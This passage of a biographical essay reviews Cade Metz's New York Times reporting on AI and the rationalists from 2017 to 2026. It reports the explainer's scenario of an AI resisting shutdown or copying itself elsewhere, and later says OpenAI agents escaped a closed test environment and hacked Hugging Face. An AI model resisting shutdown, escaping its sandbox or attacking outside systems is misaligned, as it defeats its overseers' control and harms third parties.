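Reason also rejected the idea that a psychiatrist's blog could represent the thinking of Silicon Valley. Metz's article had linked Alexander to conservative figures in the industry, such as the investor Peter Thiel. Alexander said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and talked with him for about two sentences. The economics writer Noah Smith replied to Metz with a post called "Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists".

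The numbers support the critics. About 8,000 people answered the blog's reader survey in 2020, and the Bay Area had roughly 387,000 technology workers. Even if the true readership was four times as large and every reader worked in Bay Area technology, only about 8 per cent of those workers would have read the blog. Only about 40 per cent of survey respondents worked in computing.

Newcomer agreed with Smith about the industry but didn't think this contradicted the article. He was interested in a few powerful investors and executives who rarely explain their politics in public, so reporters look for clues in what those people read. This is a reasonable motive for a story, but reading a blog is weak evidence that someone shares its opinions, let alone those of its commenters.

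Metz had a stronger case on AI. Altman told him that the blog was essential reading among "the people inventing the future", and in 2024 Metz reminded Davis that OpenAI's public reply to a lawsuit by Elon Musk mentions Slate Star Codex. Greer thought the rationalists' campaign for donations to prevent an AI catastrophe was so absurd that the Times had not even noticed it. But the article does discuss the fear of AI at DeepMind, and that part has held up better than the pages on politics.

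### The "techno-religion" article

On 4 August 2025 the Times published Metz's "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", about the rationalists' meeting place in Berkeley, Lighthaven, and their winter gathering, the Secular Solstice. This time AI was the main subject. Metz wrote that the technology industry was reckoning with the rationalists' beliefs, whether or not they were right in their "near-religious concerns". In an audio commentary he said there was "no hard evidence" that AI would soon match the human brain, and called the prediction "an argument based on faith".

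Davis interviewed him again eight days later and published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025). Davis asked why Metz had not written "concerns". Metz answered that people in the community used stronger religious language about themselves, and that ordinary readers needed to know that nobody could say how today's systems would destroy humanity. One reader of the interview added that many Times readers are religious and would not take the comparison as an insult. That may excuse "near-religious", but "based on faith" is hard to read the same way because it follows "no hard evidence".

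Davis cited the research group METR, which had found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that the same group had found AI tools slowing programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. Both are fair points about the forecast, and Davis told him that they would have been great in the article. (Metz also called the trend lines "logarithmic, they're not exponential", which is a mistake: anything that keeps doubling at a fixed interval grows exponentially, and a logarithmic scale merely draws it as a straight line.)

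Davis then mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, the central figure of *Genius Makers*, who put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent and whose worry did not come from the rationalists. Metz said he had challenged Hinton too, and that many of Hinton's students disagreed with him. Davis thought this showed two groups of experts who disagreed, only one of which Metz had described as relying on faith.

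Metz's subject had changed more than his treatment of the rationalists. He now focused on AI instead of the far right and the quarrel over free speech, and he credited the rationalists with driving much of what was happening in the industry. But he still conveyed his doubts about them through his choice of words, as he had in 2021, when he described them as re-examining the world through "cold and careful thought".

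## Covering AI for The New York Times, 2017 to 2026

In his biography on the Times website, Metz describes his job as finding advances that most people don't yet know of but that are likely to change society. When Duke University asked him in 2021 which of his articles he would most like people to read, he chose two from 2020. "An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away", which he wrote with Adam Satariano, is about software that authorities in the United States and Europe used to predict crime and to decide how closely to supervise people on probation. "Riding Out Quarantine With a Chatbot Friend" is about people who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, during the first coronavirus lockdowns.

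The chatbot article fits his description of the job well, since it appeared more than two years before ChatGPT. Both articles are about people who have to live with a technology someone else invented, and *Genius Makers* contains little about such people.

The Times had hired him to cover emerging technology in general, but by 2026 he was writing mostly about AI companies. The newspaper's technology page from 20 January, *Technology* (2026), lists four articles he wrote in the previous two weeks or so. All four are about AI, though two weeks is a small sample. Two cover OpenAI, which had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT and had signed a deal with the chip maker Cerebras. Another introduces Humans&, a start-up already worth $4.48 billion, and the fourth is about whether AI can generate new ideas. Other reporters wrote the page's articles on a robotic hand and on layoffs in Meta's virtual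 reality division.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 the Times published Metz's "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Geoffrey Hinton, whose auction of his own company opens *Genius Makers*, told Metz he had resigned so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He said part of him now regretted his life's work.

Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he had changed his mind. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on far more data, he began to suspect that what went on inside them was in some ways better than what goes on in a brain. He told Metz that he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing the technology. He also worried about companies letting AI systems write and run their own programs, because such systems often pick up unexpected behaviour from their training data.

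Hinton expected the competition between Google and Microsoft to grow into a global race that only international regulation could stop. He doubted that regulation would work because nobody can tell whether a company or a government is working on AI in secret, whereas building nuclear weapons is hard to hide. He wanted researchers to hold off on building larger systems until they understood whether they could control them. Metz added that many other experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, called the threat hypothetical.

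Hinton objected to the article the same day. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reprinted his tweet, in which he complained that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had left to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported this as a denial.

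The two accounts are closer than the tweet suggests. Metz had written that Hinton left so that he could speak freely about the risks, which is nearly what Hinton wrote. The implication Hinton disliked probably came from Metz's statement that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. The accounts differ more on Google's conduct. In the article, Hinton said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but was now racing to catch up because Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine. His praise of Google in the tweet has no such time limit. Hinton was correcting the article's emphasis, and by his account none of its facts were wrong.

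### Explaining how AI could destroy humanity

At the end of that May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Metz appeared on an NPR podcast to explain a letter of this kind and why the technology had reached a turning point. On 10 June the Times published his explainer, "How Could A.I. Destroy Humanity?"

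Metz wrote in his own voice that the systems of the time could not destroy humanity, that some of them could barely add and subtract, and that the warnings had given few details. He then reported some details from the people who were worried. In their scenario, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems because it is efficient. A system may pursue a different goal from the one its owners meant to give it. The standard example is a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns everything it can reach into paper clips. If people try to switch the system off, it resists or copies itself elsewhere, since it can't reach its goal once it is off.

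Yoshua Bengio told Metz that existing systems were nowhere near posing such a risk, but that nobody could be sure about the next few years. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the idea was far-fetched. Metz also described AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn a chatbot into an agent that takes actions on a computer, and noted that it tended to get stuck in endless loops.

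The explainer is fairer to people worried about AI than his later writing on the rationalists, because readers can follow each step of the argument and decide which to doubt.

### Training data and the lawsuit

On 27 December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, which meant that Metz was now covering a company his employer was suing. The Times accused them of copying millions of its articles without permission to train chatbots that now compete with it for readers. Both companies deny the claims. OpenAI argues that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some uses of a work without permission.

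The following April, he published "How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I." with Cecilia Kang, Sheera Frenkel, Stuart A. Thompson and Nico Grant. They reported that OpenAI had run short of good English text by late 2021. Its researchers built a speech recognition program, Whisper, and used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, although some employees had discussed whether this broke YouTube's rules. OpenAI then used the text to train GPT-4. Greg Brockman, whom Metz had interviewed for Wired when OpenAI was four months old, personally helped collect the videos.

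Some people at Google, which owns YouTube, knew what OpenAI was doing. According to the article, they didn't stop it because Google was transcribing YouTube videos to train its own models and feared drawing attention to that. At Meta, managers and lawyers discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster for its books and taking copyrighted material from the internet even if lawsuits followed. The reporters had recordings of those meetings.

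An article about how OpenAI collects other people's work serves the interests of a newspaper that is suing OpenAI over that practice, but the reporters treated Google and Meta, which the Times had not sued, just as severely. The recordings are also better evidence than accounts from unnamed insiders, who might have had their own reasons to talk.

The Times handles the conflict by disclosing it. Metz's article of 20 February 2026 on code generators, *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet*, notes in brackets that the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for "copyright infringement of news content related to A.I. systems" and that the companies deny the claim. OpenAI appears in the second paragraph, but the disclosure comes more than halfway through, so some readers will have stopped before they reach it. Those who do reach it have to judge for themselves whether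 the conflict affected the reporting.

The case was still under way that autumn. RSS Parrot's *NYT > Technology* (2026), an automated feed of the newspaper's headlines, carried news of new court filings on 4 September. Two weeks later it carried a report on unsealed documents in which Microsoft employees discussed whether OpenAI had taken part in the "largest theft of labor in human history".

### Doubts about AGI

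In May 2025 Metz published "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". Sam Altman had told President Trump that AGI would arrive before the end of his term, and Elon Musk thought it might come that year. Metz contrasted their predictions with the view of Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who had co-founded the AI company Cohere. Frosst said that current systems predict the next most likely word, which is very different from what people do.

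Metz also cited a survey by the field's main American academic society, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought existing methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. Xataka On's *Every AI Company Promises AGI Is Coming Soon* makes the same case and adds the doubts of Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students Hinton had brought to Google. The survey is decent evidence of what academics believed but weaker evidence of what the companies would do, because the question was about scaling up existing methods and the companies could change them.

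Metz's own judgement was harsher than the opinions he reported. He wrote that scientists had no hard evidence that the technology could do even some of the simpler things a brain does, such as recognising irony, and that predictions of imminent AGI rested on statistical extrapolation and "wishful thinking". When ZMD challenged him that August, he was more moderate. He accepted that there were trend lines and arguments, but said that people were promising AGI in a year or two and "we don't know how to get there".

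This is true, but it is weaker evidence than Metz thought. *Genius Makers* is largely about people who didn't know how to achieve their goals. In the years before AlexNet, nobody could have explained how a network would learn to recognise a dog. Someone who simply extrapolated would still have made better predictions than most of the experts, because more data and faster chips turned out to be most of the answer.

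### The code generators

The February 2026 article is about code generators, AI systems that write computer programs from instructions in plain language. It opens with Perry Metzger, who has been building software since the 1970s. In January he and his business partner used OpenAI's code generator, Codex, to make an online word processor similar to Google Docs. The job took two days, and Metzger thought it would have taken them at least two months by hand. He told Metz that he now supervises code generators "as they do the work."

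In early February investors had sold shares in software companies because they expected code generators to undercut them, and people had begun to worry about programmers' jobs and then about office jobs in general. Metz responded that the tools still need a great deal of supervision, based on interviews with more than 50 researchers, programmers, security experts and others who had built, used or examined the technology "over the past several years". The phrase could mean that the interviews go back several years, in which case some were about much weaker systems.

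His other main evidence came from Carnegie Mellon University, where Bogdan Vasilescu helped lead two studies of experienced programmers, one published in November 2025 and the other in late January. Both found that code generators sped up work in the short term but could make the code worse, which usually slows a project later. Programmers call this technical debt. When a team accepts code it only half understands, finding faults in it takes longer. Technical debt also includes security holes, and Metz had a recent example in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht had built with an agent's help. Within days thousands of agents were chatting there, and security experts found that the site exposed the private information of the people who ran them.

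Metz reported that most experts expected code generators to replace junior programmers but disagreed about other programmers. Grady Booch, a former chief scientist at IBM Research, predicted more work for skilled programmers. Without citing a source for either claim, Metz wrote that the tools "cannot match the many skills of experienced programmers" and that only large companies, with their enormous teams, could build the most complex applications.

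Near the end, Metz reported the main objection, which was that the Carnegie Mellon studies did not cover the newest systems, some of which had come out that same month. Many researchers and programmers dismissed the studies for this reason and said the newest systems no longer slowed development. Metz printed the objection without testing it, though evidence was available. Two days earlier, the programmer Willison (2026) had linked to a Times opinion piece in which Paul Ford wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Metzger's two days in January also support the objection. One programmer's estimate is much weaker evidence than a study, but studies of older tools can't show whether newer ones slow development.

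The headline promises more than the article delivers. It is about white-collar jobs, but nearly all the evidence is about programming, and a lawyer or an accountant would learn little about their own prospects. The print edition had a more accurate one, "A.I. Isn't Taking All Work Done by Coders, for Now". (The Times's only correction was to a caption that had misspelled Vasilescu's first name.)

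### What AI systems had done by late 2026

Large rewrites soon tested the claim about enormous teams. Jarred Sumner's "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026) described how Claude translated Bun, a widely used programming tool of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. According to "The Codebase Rewrite is Back" (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer did most of this work with a team's support, and he thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

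Metz was right about supervision, since an experienced engineer was in charge both times. He was too confident about team size. A rewrite is easier than a new product because the old program shows what the new one has to do and engineers can compare the two. These cases therefore don't prove that one person could build the next Google Docs. But half a million lines in 11 days is far more than a reader of his article would have expected five months earlier. It is too early to know whether the new code will be expensive to maintain, as the Carnegie Mellon team would predict.

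AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In his January article on new ideas, Metz had reported a debate over whether systems like OpenAI's GPT-5 could do research on their own. In October, according to Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles that require setting many switches to true or false so that a long list of conditions all hold. Trying every combination of 100 switches takes about 10³⁰ attempts, and each additional switch doubles that number. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could avoid this exponential growth. A month before the announcements, a mathematician had already said "The game is up" about his own field in Wright's *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won* (2026).

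Metz's May 2025 forecast could still be right, because AGI would have to do much more than write proofs and programs. Those tasks are unusual in that a computer can check the results, and Metz acknowledged at the time that AI was improving steadily at both. His reasons have held up less well than his forecast. The trend lines he had grouped with wishful thinking predicted progress in mathematics and programming well, and a reader who trusted them would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who trusted his article.

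### "The Call"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

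Two days later Metz joined Natalie Kitroeff on the Times programme "The Call" for the episode "Could A.I. Really Kill All Humans?" The Times advertised it as a guide to what was at stake, similar to his June 2023 explainer. The warnings had changed less than the people giving them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) set out two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Hinton had described both to Metz three years earlier.

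The complaint about missing details had also persisted. Forlini found Coxon's post vague and wanted documents, named projects or a proposed law, though she credited him for giving up his Anthropic shares. In 2023, the closest thing to a dangerous agent that Metz could cite was AutoGPT, which got stuck in loops. But by the time he appeared on "The Call", OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

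Metz's job description had changed less than the field he covered. The note under the February article still describes him as a reporter who covers AI, driverless cars, robotics, virtual reality "and other emerging areas of technology". According to the line below his byline, he has covered artificial intelligence for more than 15 years. That figure is generous, because 15 years earlier he was just joining Wired, where he first wrote about databases.
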